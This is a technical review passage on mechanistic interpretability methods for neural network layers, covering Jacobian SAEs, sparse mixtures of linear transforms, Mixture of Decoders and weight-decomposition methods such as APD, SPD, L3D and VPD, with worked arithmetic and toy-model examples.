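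Labelling a connection is also harder than labelling a latent. An analyst could look for text on which the input latent, the output latent or the derivative between them is largest. In a small sample from Pythia-70m, the correlations between these three were mostly around 0.1, although Farnik and colleagues had expected them to rise and fall together. An analyst may therefore learn little about when the connection matters from text that strongly activates both latents. Farnik and colleagues call the problem "very subtle and complex" and leave it to future work.

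Farnik et al. also did not compare JSAEs with transcoders. They think the two methods address different questions, so a meaningful quantitative comparison would require much better ways of evaluating explanations of MLP circuits. Interventions might allow a partial comparison, since both methods yield predictions about how removing part of the input should change the model's output. Farnik agreed with a reader that the paper would have benefited from a clear win on some interpretability measure or a compelling example.

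## Mixtures of linear transforms

A transcoder latent always writes the same direction to the residual stream, and only the strength varies. That suits a step like "if the text mentions Dallas, add Texas", but it makes general rules awkward to describe. Lindsey and colleagues raise this problem in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*. Their transcoders split addition into latents that work like entries in a table, each covering one case such as "6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10)", where "mod 10" means keeping only the last digit. The model itself may use one geometric rule for every case. The table is accurate in a sense, but it makes the rule hard to see and requires many latents. Lindsey and colleagues expect that a transcoder covering all of a model's computation would need an "astronomical" number of latents and many more parameters than the model has.

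### Digits on a circle

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a layer represents the ten digits as points on a circle, 36 degrees apart, with 0 at 0 degrees. Adding 3 then means turning by 3 × 36 = 108 degrees. The digit 2, at 72 degrees, moves to 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. The digit 9, at 324 degrees, moves to 432 degrees, which is the same as 72, the position of 2, and 2 is the last digit of 12. In coordinates, the turn is

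new x = −0.31 · x − 0.95 · y

new y = 0.95 · x − 0.31 · y

These four numbers stay the same whichever digit the rotation acts on. Ten rotations, each switched on by one value of the second digit, can therefore replace a table with a hundred entries:

| | units for last digits | units for last two digits | active on one sum |
|--|--|--|--|
| lookup latents | 100 | 10,000 | 1 |
| gated rotations | 10 | 100 | 1 |

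L0, the usual measure of sparsity, is the same for both, so it is no reason to prefer the rotations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, also uses modular addition to explain why an operation can be a better unit than a feature.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found circles like these in the open model Llama-3.1-8B when it adds two numbers up to 100. In one MLP layer, the addition depends mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. Setting them to zero cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero left it at 86%. Together, the 28 neurons write the sum onto circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle that repeats every 10, the sums 14 and 24 share a position, and the circle that repeats every 2 only separates odd sums from even ones.

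A model can represent values on a circle without computing by rotating around it. Llama also places the months on a circle of twelve, but it finds the month six months after August without using that circle. It adds 6 and 8 with the same 28 neurons, and later layers convert 14 to February.

It is also uncertain how closely the neurons resemble gated rotations. Each neuron multiplies two functions of the input. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 take one factor from each of the two numbers. Adding up such products can produce a rotation, because

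cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

On plain sums, however, both factors of every neuron depended on both numbers, so neither number simply selects a rotation for the other.

The lookup tables may not be universal either. In one public transcoder for the same layer of Llama, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that 87 of the 131,072 latents write to the part of the residual stream where the 28 neurons put the sum. Of these, 63 closely matched individual neurons and had similar repeating patterns of activity, so this transcoder had mostly copied the neurons instead of learning separate cases. Removing the contributions of all 87 cut accuracy from 94% to 31%. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the other 24 as artefacts of training, because removing them alone had no noticeable effect. But removing only the 63 left accuracy at 75%, which suggests that the 24 contribute when the others are missing.

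### Gates and transforms

Lindsey and colleagues replace the MLP layer with a sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT). Its output is a sum over transforms:

f(x) = g₁ · U₁V₁x + g₂ · U₂V₂x + …

gₜ = φ(eₜ · x − bₜ)

The gate gₜ is a single number that determines whether transform t is active, and how strongly. It works like the encoder of a transcoder latent. eₜ is a direction in the input space, bₜ is a threshold, and φ is a nonlinear function that leaves most gates at zero on any one input.

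The transform consists of two matrices. Vₜ reduces the input x to r numbers, and Uₜ expands these into a vector the size of the residual stream. The transform's rank, r, is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. A low rank keeps the parameter count small. If the residual stream had 4,000 dimensions, an unrestricted matrix would have 16 million parameters, while a transform of rank 32 would have 256,000.

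The direction that an active transform contributes depends on x, whereas an active latent contributes the same direction on every input. In principle, one transform could map any country to its capital, while a transcoder might need a separate latent for each country. A skip transcoder also contains a linear transform, but it has only one, which is always active.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that depends, for each transform, on

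gₜ · ‖UₜVₜ‖

The second factor is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of UₜVₜ. Like the fixed column lengths in an SAE's decoder, it stops training from lowering the penalty just by rescaling.

### Why rank limits a transcoder

The Jacobian of a transcoder is a sum of rank-one terms, one for each active latent. If 50 latents are active, the Jacobian has rank at most 50, which is usually far below the rank of the MLP layer's own Jacobian. Until a latent switches on or off, changes in the input can move the output only along combinations of 50 directions.

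The circle of digits shows what this can leave out. Suppose the layer is adding 9 to 6, and something nudges the 6 slightly towards 7. The rotation moves the answer by the same angle, from 5 towards 6. The lookup latent for "6 + 9" has only one output direction, so it can make the vector for 5 longer or shorter but cannot turn it towards 6.

A transform does not have this limit. Writing g′ for the slope of its gate, its Jacobian is

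U · (g · V + g′ · (Vx) eᵀ)

The first term is the transform acting on the change in the input, and the second is the effect of the change on the gate. Both pass through U, which has r columns, so the rank of their sum is at most r. The rank for the whole mixture is at most the sum of the ranks of its active transforms. Ten active latents allow a rank of up to 10, whereas ten active transforms of rank 128 allow up to 1,280, if the residual stream has at least that many dimensions.

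To test whether this makes a substitute more faithful, Lindsey and colleagues compare the two Jacobians on each input. They treat each matrix as one long list of numbers, compute the cosine similarity of the two lists, and average the result over many inputs. In Olah's absolute-value layer, the correct Jacobian at the repeated input had ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorising latent's had nine ones. Their similarity is

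3 / (√3 × 3) = 0.58

The measure does not depend on overall size, so a substitute whose responses were all half the correct size would still score 1. Olah's Jacobian matching would penalise that error.

### Results on Anthropic's models

The ranks of the transforms are a design choice, and Lindsey and colleagues did not explore all the options. Their best results came from a mix of sizes with many small transforms and a few large ones:

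| rank | number of transforms | total rank |
|--|--|--|
| 512 | N | 512N |
| 256 | 2N | 512N |
| 128 | 4N | 512N |
| 64 | 8N | 512N |
| 32 | 16N | 512N |

They increased N to make the mixture larger. With the same total number of parameters, this mix did better than transforms that all had the same rank.

The main experiment used the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues trained mixtures and transcoders of several sizes, doubling both the parameters and the training steps each time, which quadrupled the compute. The largest transcoders had about 10 million latents. The smallest mixtures had lower reconstruction error at the same L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute (32 times the parameters and 32 times the steps). The transcoders had almost stopped improving at the largest sizes, while the mixtures were still improving. The researchers say that poor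 tuning may have caused the transcoders' plateau.

This comparison favors the mixtures, because L0 counts an active transform and an active latent equally. A latent has two vectors of parameters, while a transform of rank r has 2r + 1. With the mix of ranks above, the average transform has as many parameters as 83 latents, so a mixture with the same number of parameters as a 10-million-latent transcoder has only about 120,000 transforms. The average active transform is probably even larger, because high-rank transforms tended to be active more often. A fairer test would match the number of active parameters, for example by comparing a mixture at an L0 of 10 with a transcoder at an L0 of 830.

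The penalty also favours combining many rank-one transforms into one transform of higher rank. A transform of rank 512 that passes on each of its 512 directions at strength 1 has a Frobenius norm of √512, or about 23. With an L1 penalty, 512 separate rank-one transforms that together compute the same map would incur a penalty of 512. In cross-layer transcoders, the penalty is similarly lower when one latent writes to many layers than when a separate latent writes to each.

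The researchers compared Jacobians on the 18-layer model from their work on circuit tracing and had not yet done so on Haiku. At the same L0, the mixtures' Jacobians agreed with the original layer's substantially better than the transcoders' did. Agreement fell as transcoders got larger, but was more stable for mixtures. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mixtures' advantage to rank. They call the work preliminary and many of its results incomplete.

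Later measurements on public models support this explanation in part. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the highest similarity that any matrix of rank L0 could reach with a layer's Jacobian. If a layer in Gemma 3 4B responded equally strongly in all 2,560 dimensions of the residual stream, a transcoder with 47 active latents could reach only

√(47 / 2560) = 0.14

Real layers respond much more strongly in some directions than in others, which raises the limit. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models tested, transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than an equal number of the layer's own neurons. Each neuron contributes a rank-one term, just as each transcoder unit does, so the rank limit cannot explain the difference, and the transcoders must have learned less faithful directions. But the neurons were already close to the calculated limit, so a substitute needs higher-rank units to agree much better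 with the layer at the same L0.

Higher agreement does not always mean a better explanation. A mixture with thousands of spare ranks can reproduce both the mechanism and the weak interference that Olah expects in a layer's Jacobian, and reproducing either one raises the similarity score.

### Mixture of Decoders

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, developed a closely related design at the same time, the Mixture of Decoders (MxD). It first computes a vector of hidden units, z = φ(Ex), with as many units as the original layer has neurons and no limit on how many are active. A sparse set of "experts" then turns z into the output:

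output = a₁ · W₁z + a₂ · W₂z + …

Here aₙ is the gate of expert n, and a top-k rule keeps K of the gates active. Giving each expert its own full matrix would be impossible in practice. For the 86,015 experts that Oldfield and colleagues used on a layer of Llama-3.2-3B, it would take 2.16 trillion parameters. They instead give all the experts one shared matrix D, and each expert has a vector cₙ that rescales the coordinates of the result. The output becomes

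output = (a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + …) ∗ (Dz)

where ∗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If Dz is (2, −1, 4) and the only active expert has a gate of 1 and the vector (1.5, 2, 0.5), the output is (3, −2, 2). This version needs 604 million parameters. Multiplying coordinates by non-zero numbers does not reduce the rank of a matrix, so every expert can have the same rank as D. In the trained layers, the experts' ranks averaged 99% of the maximum.

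The researchers trained 108 substitute layers for four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.2-3B, and ran each model with one layer replaced. MxDs harmed the models' predictions less than transcoders and skip transcoders, and the harm hardly grew as K decreased. At the smallest K, MxDs had up to ten times lower reconstruction error than transcoders. When the models continued 512 snippets of text, the versions with MxDs also reproduced the original continuation more often.

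The experts were about as specialised as transcoder latents. Some were good predictors of properties such as the topic of a news article. To test the experts' effect on the model, Oldfield and colleagues strengthened one at a time while the model continued the phrase "Let's talk about". Two language models rated how fluent the continuations were and whether they shared a theme, and the scores were similar to those for transcoders.

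The accuracy at small K is less impressive than it looks, because K does not count the thousands of hidden units in z, which can all be active and have not been interpreted. The trained MxDs also tended to learn one shared expert that applies a common base transformation to all inputs. A shared expert with a gate fixed at 1 and a vector of ones could reproduce the original layer perfectly on its own. K would then equal 1, but we would have learned nothing about how the layer works. Oldfield and colleagues could train MxDs without a shared expert and lose only a little performance, which weakens this objection, but the hidden units in those MxDs are still dense. In a MOLT, only the gates are nonlinear, so a single transform that was always on could reproduce only the linear part of the layer.

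It is also unclear why rescaling coordinates should correspond to anything the model does, since the coordinates of the residual stream have no natural meaning. A MOLT's low-rank transforms, however, can pick out any directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low rank also gives the transforms narrower and more interpretable roles, but are not yet confident about which design is better. Oldfield and colleagues trained a different mixture with low-rank experts and found that, with the number of parameters held fixed, its accuracy dropped as the rank fell, although it remained far more accurate than transcoders.

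Both designs imitate an already trained layer. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) instead builds models with gated linear neurons from the start.

### Reading a transform

To understand a transform, an analyst has to know when it is active and what it does. Working out when it is active is about as easy as for a transcoder latent. In early layers, a MOLT's transforms respond to particular tokens, and in later layers they respond to more abstract properties of the context. One high-rank transform was active on full stops, and another on Spanish text.

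The second part is much harder, because a transform has no fixed output direction to inspect. Lindsey and colleagues trained one SAE on the residual stream just before the layer and another just after it. For an earlier latent with direction d and a later latent with encoder direction e, the strength of the connection through a transform is

e · UVd

They ranked the pairs by this strength but found the results hard to interpret, probably because of interference between latents that rarely or never interact on real text. Feature absorption in either SAE can also distort this kind of interpretation.

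The researchers had more success with attribution graphs, which contain only the latents active on one prompt. They labelled each connection in a graph with the transforms that carried it. Some transforms performed computations that made sense, but many connections ran through transforms for common words such as "is" or "Assistant", whose role was unclear. A "France" latent also activated a "Paris" latent through a "France" transform. This label adds nothing to the connection between the two latents, and because the transform responds only to France, it is closer to the lookup entries the method was meant to replace than to a general rule for finding capitals.

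The labels also make the graphs more unwieldy. With 32 latents on each side of a layer, there are 1,024 possible connections, and ten active transforms turn these into 10,240 possible routes. A MOLT's penalty limits how many transforms are active, but not how many pairs of latents each one connects.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that transforms could help explain what SAEs miss. Some concepts may be too rare to get their own latent but still combine a common latent with a common transform. The error of an SAE after the layer can be rewritten as a sum over these latent-transform pairs, so part of an unexplained error node could become a series of interpretable steps. They had not yet tried this.

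## Weight decomposition on toy models with known mechanisms

Mixtures of linear transforms and transcoders are new components that an analyst trains and then compares with the model. Weight decomposition instead splits the model's own weights into parts that must sum to them, which leaves less room for structure that the model does not contain.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, explain weight decomposition with the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be spread over many neurons in several layers, but if all the network's weights are listed in one long vector, the fact corresponds to a single direction in the space of such vectors. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output on inputs that use the fact, while removing that part of the weights should have no effect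 on other inputs. Each such part is a vector called a parameter component, and weight decomposition tries to find these components.

### Three aims and a measure of length

The researchers want the components to have three properties:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Simplicity: each component has low rank and spans few layers.

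Faithfulness here concerns only the weights. It is stricter than matching outputs but does not guarantee mechanistic faithfulness. A list of the network's neurons would be perfectly faithful in this sense, but it would be long and many of the neurons would be polysemantic.

All three aims come from the principle that the best description of some data is the shortest one. Here, the description records which components the network used on each input. Naming one component out of C takes log₂ C bits, and Braun and colleagues add α bits for each rank of the component:

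length = sum over active components of (log₂ C + α · rank)

Suppose C is 1,024 and α is 8, and consider two rank-one pieces that an analyst could either keep separate or merge into one component of rank two:

| | bits if both are needed | bits if one is needed |
|--|--|--|
| separate | 36 | 18 |
| merged | 26 | 26 |

Merging two components saves 10 bits when the network needs both and adds 8 bits when it needs only one. The shortest description therefore merges components that are usually needed together. All components would merge back into the original network if α were zero, and each would have rank one if α were very large.

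Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where the researchers worked, published a post about the method. A reader of the post asked why the length should grow with rank, since recording that a component is active seems to take one entry whatever its rank. One of the researchers agreed that this part of the mathematics was "still kind of unsatisfying". Without that part, the argument justifies minimality but not simplicity.

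### Five features in two dimensions

The small network that stores five features as a pentagon in two dimensions shows what a decomposition should look like. It computes

h = W · x

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀ · h + b)

where x holds the five features and h has two numbers. If each column of W has length one, W is

| | feature 1 | feature 2 | feature 3 | feature 4 | feature 5 |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| first dimension | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
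| second dimension | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

W is the sum of five matrices, each of which keeps one column of W and is zero everywhere else. Each matrix has rank one, so it reads a single direction from its input and writes a single direction to its output. If only feature 2 is active, h is the second column of W, and the other four matrices contribute nothing because they multiply zeros. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) interprets the pieces of language models by the directions they read and write.

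A matrix with two rows has rank at most two, so singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, yields at most two pieces. Most features would need both. If each of five features appears independently on 5% of inputs, the network needs an average of 0.25 pieces per input when the matrix is split into five pieces, one per feature, and about 0.45 when it is split into two. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) allows more pieces than rows or columns so that the pieces can match mechanisms that act on features in superposition.

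The pieces are harder to separate on the output side because the features overlap in h. With only feature 2 active, Wᵀ · h is 0.31, 1, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. Removing the piece for feature 1 lowers the first value from 0.31 to 0. If b is −0.31, adding it and applying ReLU turns either value into 0, so the removal doesn't change the output. An analyst therefore can't tell from the matrix alone whether removing a piece will change the output, because that also depends on the bias and ReLU.

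### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

Braun and colleagues' method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), starts with a set of candidate components and trains them in repeated steps:

1. It runs the network and uses gradients to estimate how much the output depends on each component.
2. It keeps the components with the highest estimates, adds them together and runs the network again with only those weights.
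3. It adjusts the components to bring the second output closer to the first.

The loss is

loss = ‖θ − (P₁ + P₂ + …)‖² + β · D(full output, sparse output) + γ · Σ σᵖ

where θ is the vector of original weights, the P's are the components and D measures the difference between the two outputs. The last term, for simplicity, sums the singular values σ of the active components, each raised to a power p below 1. Singular values give the strength of a matrix in each of its independent directions. With p = ½, a matrix with one singular value of 4 has a penalty of 2, while a matrix with two singular values of 2 has a penalty of 2.83. The term therefore favours low rank.

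These aims still permit fake solutions. For example, the weight of a network that multiplies its input by 3 can be split into three components: 3 for positive inputs, 3 for negative inputs, and −3 as filler. They add up to 3, and one component is enough for any input, but the network has no separate mechanisms for positive and negative numbers. Braun and colleagues exclude such cases by counting components as inactive only if removing any combination of them, fully or partly, leaves the output unchanged. This split fails that test because removing only the filler doubles the output. Testing every combination would take far too long, so APD relies on the gradient estimates instead.

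The researchers tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. With five features in two dimensions, it found one component per feature. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true columns, but had only 89% of the correct length. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the length 94%. The researchers suspect that the simplicity penalty contributes to this shrinkage.

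Another network had to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. Giving each neuron one function would leave half of the functions uncomputed, so the network spread each function over several shared neurons. APD found a component for each function that used the same neurons as the original network. When the researchers removed half of the components at random, the output changed little as long as the components for the active inputs remained; otherwise, the error rose sharply. Some components also helped compute a second function, which was more common when the 50 neurons were split between two layers.

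APD was impractical for larger networks. Each component can be as big as the whole network, and the number of components may grow with the network, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion numbers in the worst case. The analyst also has to guess in advance how many components an input uses, and the results depend heavily on that guess. Apollo Research called the training "painfully brittle". Gradients can also miss important weights. For example, when an attention head attends almost entirely to one token, changing the weights slightly has almost no effect, although removing them might change the output.

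### Rank-one pieces and random ablation

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) redesigned the method to avoid these problems. The new method, SPD, splits each matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which the analyst then groups into larger components. For a 50 by 1,000 matrix, each subcomponent can be described with 1,050 numbers, compared with 50,000 for a full component.

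SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with a learned prediction of causal importance. The causal importance g of a subcomponent on an input is a number between 0 and 1, and an analyst can ablate up to a fraction 1 − g of the subcomponent without changing the output. If g is 0.95, for example, the analyst can ablate up to 5% of it. A tiny network for each subcomponent predicts g from how strongly the input points in the direction that the subcomponent reads.

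Training multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a new random number between 0 and 1 each time. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between fully removed and fully present. The loss has four terms:

- the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents;
- the change in output when all matrices use the randomly reduced subcomponents;
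- the same change when only one layer at a time uses them, which gives a less noisy signal;
- a penalty on the causal importances, which pushes them towards 0.

The penalty lowers g until the random reductions start to damage the output. The penalty does not act on the size of the weights, so the subcomponents don't shrink as APD's components did.

The randomness also rules out the filler trick. On a positive input x, the component for positive numbers has g = 1 and the other two have g = 0, so the output is (3 + 3r₁ − 3r₂) · x. This is correct only if r₁ and r₂ happen to be equal. Before SPD existed, a reader commenting on Apollo Research's post *Attribution-based parameter decomposition* suspected that learned masks might produce mechanisms that the model does not have. The researchers replied, by the same reasoning, that the masks can't do any useful computation themselves, because the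 output has to stay the same when inactive components come back on.

However, random sampling tests some combinations very rarely. Suppose several identical subcomponents feed an output that is correct as long as their multipliers add up to at least 1. If there are two and training sets g to 0 for both, the output is wrong on half the draws. If there are ten, it is wrong on only one in 3.6 million, so training would probably treat all ten as unimportant even though removing them all breaks the network. The later *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* chooses ablations adversarially instead.

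### How well SPD recovers the mechanisms

On the superposition networks, SPD matched the true columns more closely than APD. The table gives the average cosine similarity and the average ratio of lengths:

| | APD, cosine | APD, length | SPD, cosine | SPD, length |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
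| 5 in 2, with an identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

The last two networks have an extra identity matrix in the middle, which passes on its input unchanged. A transcoder trained on such a matrix would be prone to feature splitting. Braun and colleagues had argued that weight decomposition would not be, because with extra pieces the sum would no longer equal the original matrix. In the five-feature network, a rank-one piece that passes on one feature at full strength would give the correct output whenever that feature is active alone, but five such pieces would add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix. SPD instead found two subcomponents that add up to the identity and are active together on almost every input. The researchers expected this result, although the choice of those two subcomponents is arbitrary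 and only their sum is meaningful.

In the network with 100 functions, SPD split the neurons' input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per function, as APD had done. It split their output matrix into 50 subcomponents that were all active together, which amounts to a single component of rank 50. APD had divided the output matrix into about 100 parts, one per function, and Braun and colleagues had counted this as a success. Bushnaq and colleagues, who include two of the same lead researchers, now attribute APD's division to a badly chosen setting and say they were originally unsure which answer was right. The mechanisms of this toy model were therefore not fully known in advance, and the researchers decided what they were partly from the results of the method they were testing.

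SPD's decomposition also depends on the strength of the penalty on causal importance. Many subcomponents are active for each function if the penalty is too weak, and the output matrix breaks into roughly 100 parts again if it is too strong. Too strong a penalty also makes the reconstruction worse, which gives researchers a reason to reject it even if they don't know the correct decomposition.

SPD also handled networks that spread the functions over two or three layers, whereas APD struggled with more than two. Results for these deeper networks varied with the random starting values. The researchers grouped the subcomponents by hand, using their knowledge of the task, so a network with unknown mechanisms would need an automatic method for this step.

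### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

Two months before SPD, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) took a different approach in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. Their method, L3D, runs the network on an input and compares the output with its output on another, randomly chosen input. It then calculates a gradient, which has one entry per weight and describes how changing that weight would move the first output towards or away from the second. L3D learns a set of low-rank directions, called subnetworks, such that a few of them can approximately rebuild the gradient for any pair of inputs.

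These subnetworks need not sum to the original weights. They describe which small weight changes matter together, so they show where a computation is sensitive but do not fully decompose the network.

L3D recovered all five features in the pentagon network, with a reconstruction error of 19%. In a second network, each output was a weighted sum of ten inputs that passed through five hidden dimensions. L3D's error was 6.4%, and the weights the researchers read off the subnetworks correlated closely with the true ones (r² = 0.92). A third network's task was to square each of five inputs. L3D found one subnetwork per input but had an error of 32%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute mostly to a setting that allowed only half a subnetwork per input on average. When they moved the weights along one subnetwork, the relevant output changed far more than the others.

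Chrisman and colleagues also tried L3D on one attention block of a language model with 8 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Many of the 100 subnetworks had a recognisable role, such as predicting "you" after "Thank" or the name of a second character after "Lily and". But the error was 40%, so much of the gradient remained unexplained. For a block of a small image model, the error was 23%, but the subnetworks were harder to interpret. They are unsure how often gradients, which describe only small changes, reflect what a whole mechanism does.

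### An induction model and two sentences in GPT-2

Christensen and Smith extended SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (November 2025). The same word can matter at one position in a text and not at another, so they gave the networks that predict causal importance access to the other tokens.

The first test used a model with two attention layers of one head each. In each training sequence, a special token appears once at a random position and again at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed the special token's first appearance. In the expected solution, the first layer marks the token that follows the special one, and an induction head in the second layer copies it.

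SPD recovered this circuit. It found one subcomponent in each query and key matrix and in the first value matrix. The second value matrix had 11, with about five active at a time, probably because the copied token could be any of 128. The decomposed model's output closely matched the original's. Its attention patterns also matched closely in the second layer but differed noticeably in the first, which suggests that the two models may carry out the first step slightly differently.

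Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and the equivalent for Tiger Woods and golf. The model needed 96 subcomponents. Two in the first MLP layer were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name, and one only on "Woods". Suppressing the directions of these subcomponents in the original model made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on other facts. The model could still name Tiger Woods as the most famous golfer, so the edit removed only the link from athlete to sport.

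Two sentences use very little of a model, so the decomposition can add new computation in the weights they don't use. Christensen and Smith therefore added a loss computed with only some layers replaced at a time. The suppression test is stronger evidence because it changes the original model. Still, a subcomponent that only has to distinguish two athletes could respond to much else in ordinary text. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) later introduced a method for decomposing only the mechanisms that a chosen set of data uses.

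### Whether mechanisms add up in the weights

All the versions that split weights assume that a network's mechanisms add up to its weights and that only a few of them are needed for each input. Braun and colleagues call this assumption parameter linearity, and they regard whether it holds for real networks as an empirical question. In support of it, they cite theoretical work on computation in superposition, in which a network computes more functions than it has neurons. The known constructions add the weights of many small mechanisms together, and the interference stays small if few are active at once, but this does not show that training produces such networks. Braun and colleagues also argue that a network can't have more independent mechanisms than it has weights, even though it can represent far more features than it has dimensions. Requiring the components to add up to the weights should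 therefore exclude false structure without excluding real mechanisms.

The toy models test the assumption less severely than they seem to. Chrisman and colleagues point out that in the pentagon network each weight belongs to only one mechanism, so splitting the matrix by column is enough. In the network with 100 functions, the mechanisms share neurons, but each function has nearly separate weights leading into them, because 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions are almost at right angles to each other. In a real model, features probably overlap on both sides of a layer, which, according to a note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, forces the weights between them into superposition too. Chrisman and colleagues built their network of weighted sums to have overlapping mechanisms, and L3D's success there is some evidence that methods of this kind can handle them.

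Neurons that respond only to a combination of inputs, such as ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1), also remain hard to explain. When both inputs are 1, the decomposition correctly identifies both subcomponents as causally important, but an analyst still has to work out that the neuron activates only when both inputs are active.

Real networks may also lack sparse mechanisms. One commenter on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* doubted that transformers are sparse enough, but thought small ones might still have sparse explanations because the world they model probably does. A reply suggested that circuits are much harder to separate if they are in use almost all the time or always in use together. This limitation follows from the objective, because no ablation that preserves the output can separate two mechanisms that are active on every input. Any computation that a language model performs on every token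 could therefore remain one large, unexplained component.

Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters* calls components that meet all the requirements "strong candidates" for a network's true mechanisms. The toy results support this cautious wording, because they show that the objective can lead to the right answer and that training can sometimes reach it. But the researchers could check each toy decomposition against an answer they expected and adjust the settings when it looked wrong. They have no such answer for a language model, so a decomposition with badly chosen settings might look as convincing as APD's did.

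## Weight decomposition of a small language model

When Goodfire's researchers first applied SPD to language models, they found faults that had not appeared in toy networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* had tested its results only with random ablations, and the researchers concluded that they had underestimated the importance of the worst case. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (May 2026) introduces their replacement for SPD, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), and applies it to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text.

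VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and its learned predictions of causal importance. It randomly ablates the subcomponents predicted to be unimportant, and also searches for the combination of ablations that does the most damage.

### Two components that cancel

Suppose a model gives some token a score of 10. Component A adds 5 to this score and component B subtracts 5.

| | score |
|--|--|
| A and B both present | 10 |
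| both removed | 10 |
| only A removed | 5 |
| only B removed | 15 |

Removing all the supposedly unimportant components at once would not change the output here, so a method that tests only this would classify both A and B as unimportant. VPD keeps the stricter rule from APD and SPD that the output must stay the same whichever combination of unimportant components is removed, which makes both A and B important.

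The stricter rule matters when analysts combine explanations. Suppose the explanation for one prompt leaves out both A and B, while another prompt's explanation includes A but not B. A model containing everything in the two explanations has A without B, so its score on the first prompt is 15 instead of 10. If both explanations had satisfied the stricter rule, the combined model would still give the right output on both prompts.

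Random ablation would soon expose a single pair like this, but it can miss an effect spread over many subcomponents. Suppose 100 subcomponents each add 0.1 to the score and another 100 each subtract 0.1. Multiplying each by its own random number between 0 and 1 typically moves the score by only about 0.4, because the changes mostly cancel. Removing only the second 100 raises it by 10.

VPD looks for such combinations by gradient ascent. It starts with some amount of each unimportant subcomponent and calculates how changing each amount would affect the output error. It then moves all the amounts in the direction that increases the error, keeps them within the permitted range, and repeats. Training adjusts the subcomponents and their predicted importances to reduce the error this search finds.

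The search can also be too strict. In a network with superposition, inactive mechanisms still add a little interference, and the 200 small contributions could be just this interference. An adversary that kept only the positive ones on a particular input could break a decomposition that most people would consider correct. When evaluating a decomposition, the researchers therefore make the adversary apply the same ablations to every text in a batch, so that it has to exploit systematic faults instead of the noise in one text. They have not settled how much robustness a decomposition needs.

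VPD also adds a penalty meant to separate unrelated mechanisms that share a subcomponent. For a subcomponent that is fully important s times in a batch, the penalty is proportional to

s · log₂(1 + s)

One subcomponent used eight times has a penalty of 25.4, while two subcomponents used four times each have a combined penalty of 18.6. The older penalty, which only adds up the importances, is the same in both cases.

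### Ten thousand subcomponents

The decomposition split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents and left out the embeddings. Of these subcomponents, 9,972 were live, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. On an average token, 205 subcomponents, or about 2% of the live ones, had an importance above zero. Any part of a matrix that the subcomponents did not reproduce went into a remainder, which training treated as unimportant and pushed toward zero.

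The next table gives the model's loss with different parts of the decomposition switched on. The last column converts each loss into the share of the original model's pretraining compute needed to reach it. Gao and colleagues used the same measure for their SAE on GPT-4.

| | loss | share of pretraining compute |
|--|--|--|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
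| only the important ones | 2.94 | 12% |

The last row matters most to an analyst, who would want to read only the important subcomponents. The score of 12% with all 24 matrices decomposed looks good next to GPT-4's 10% with an SAE at a single layer, but the two models differ enormously in size, and the researchers caution that the comparison assumes both were trained about equally efficiently.

The adversarial results are much worse. They are given as KL divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original's and is 0 if they match:

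| steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|--|--|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

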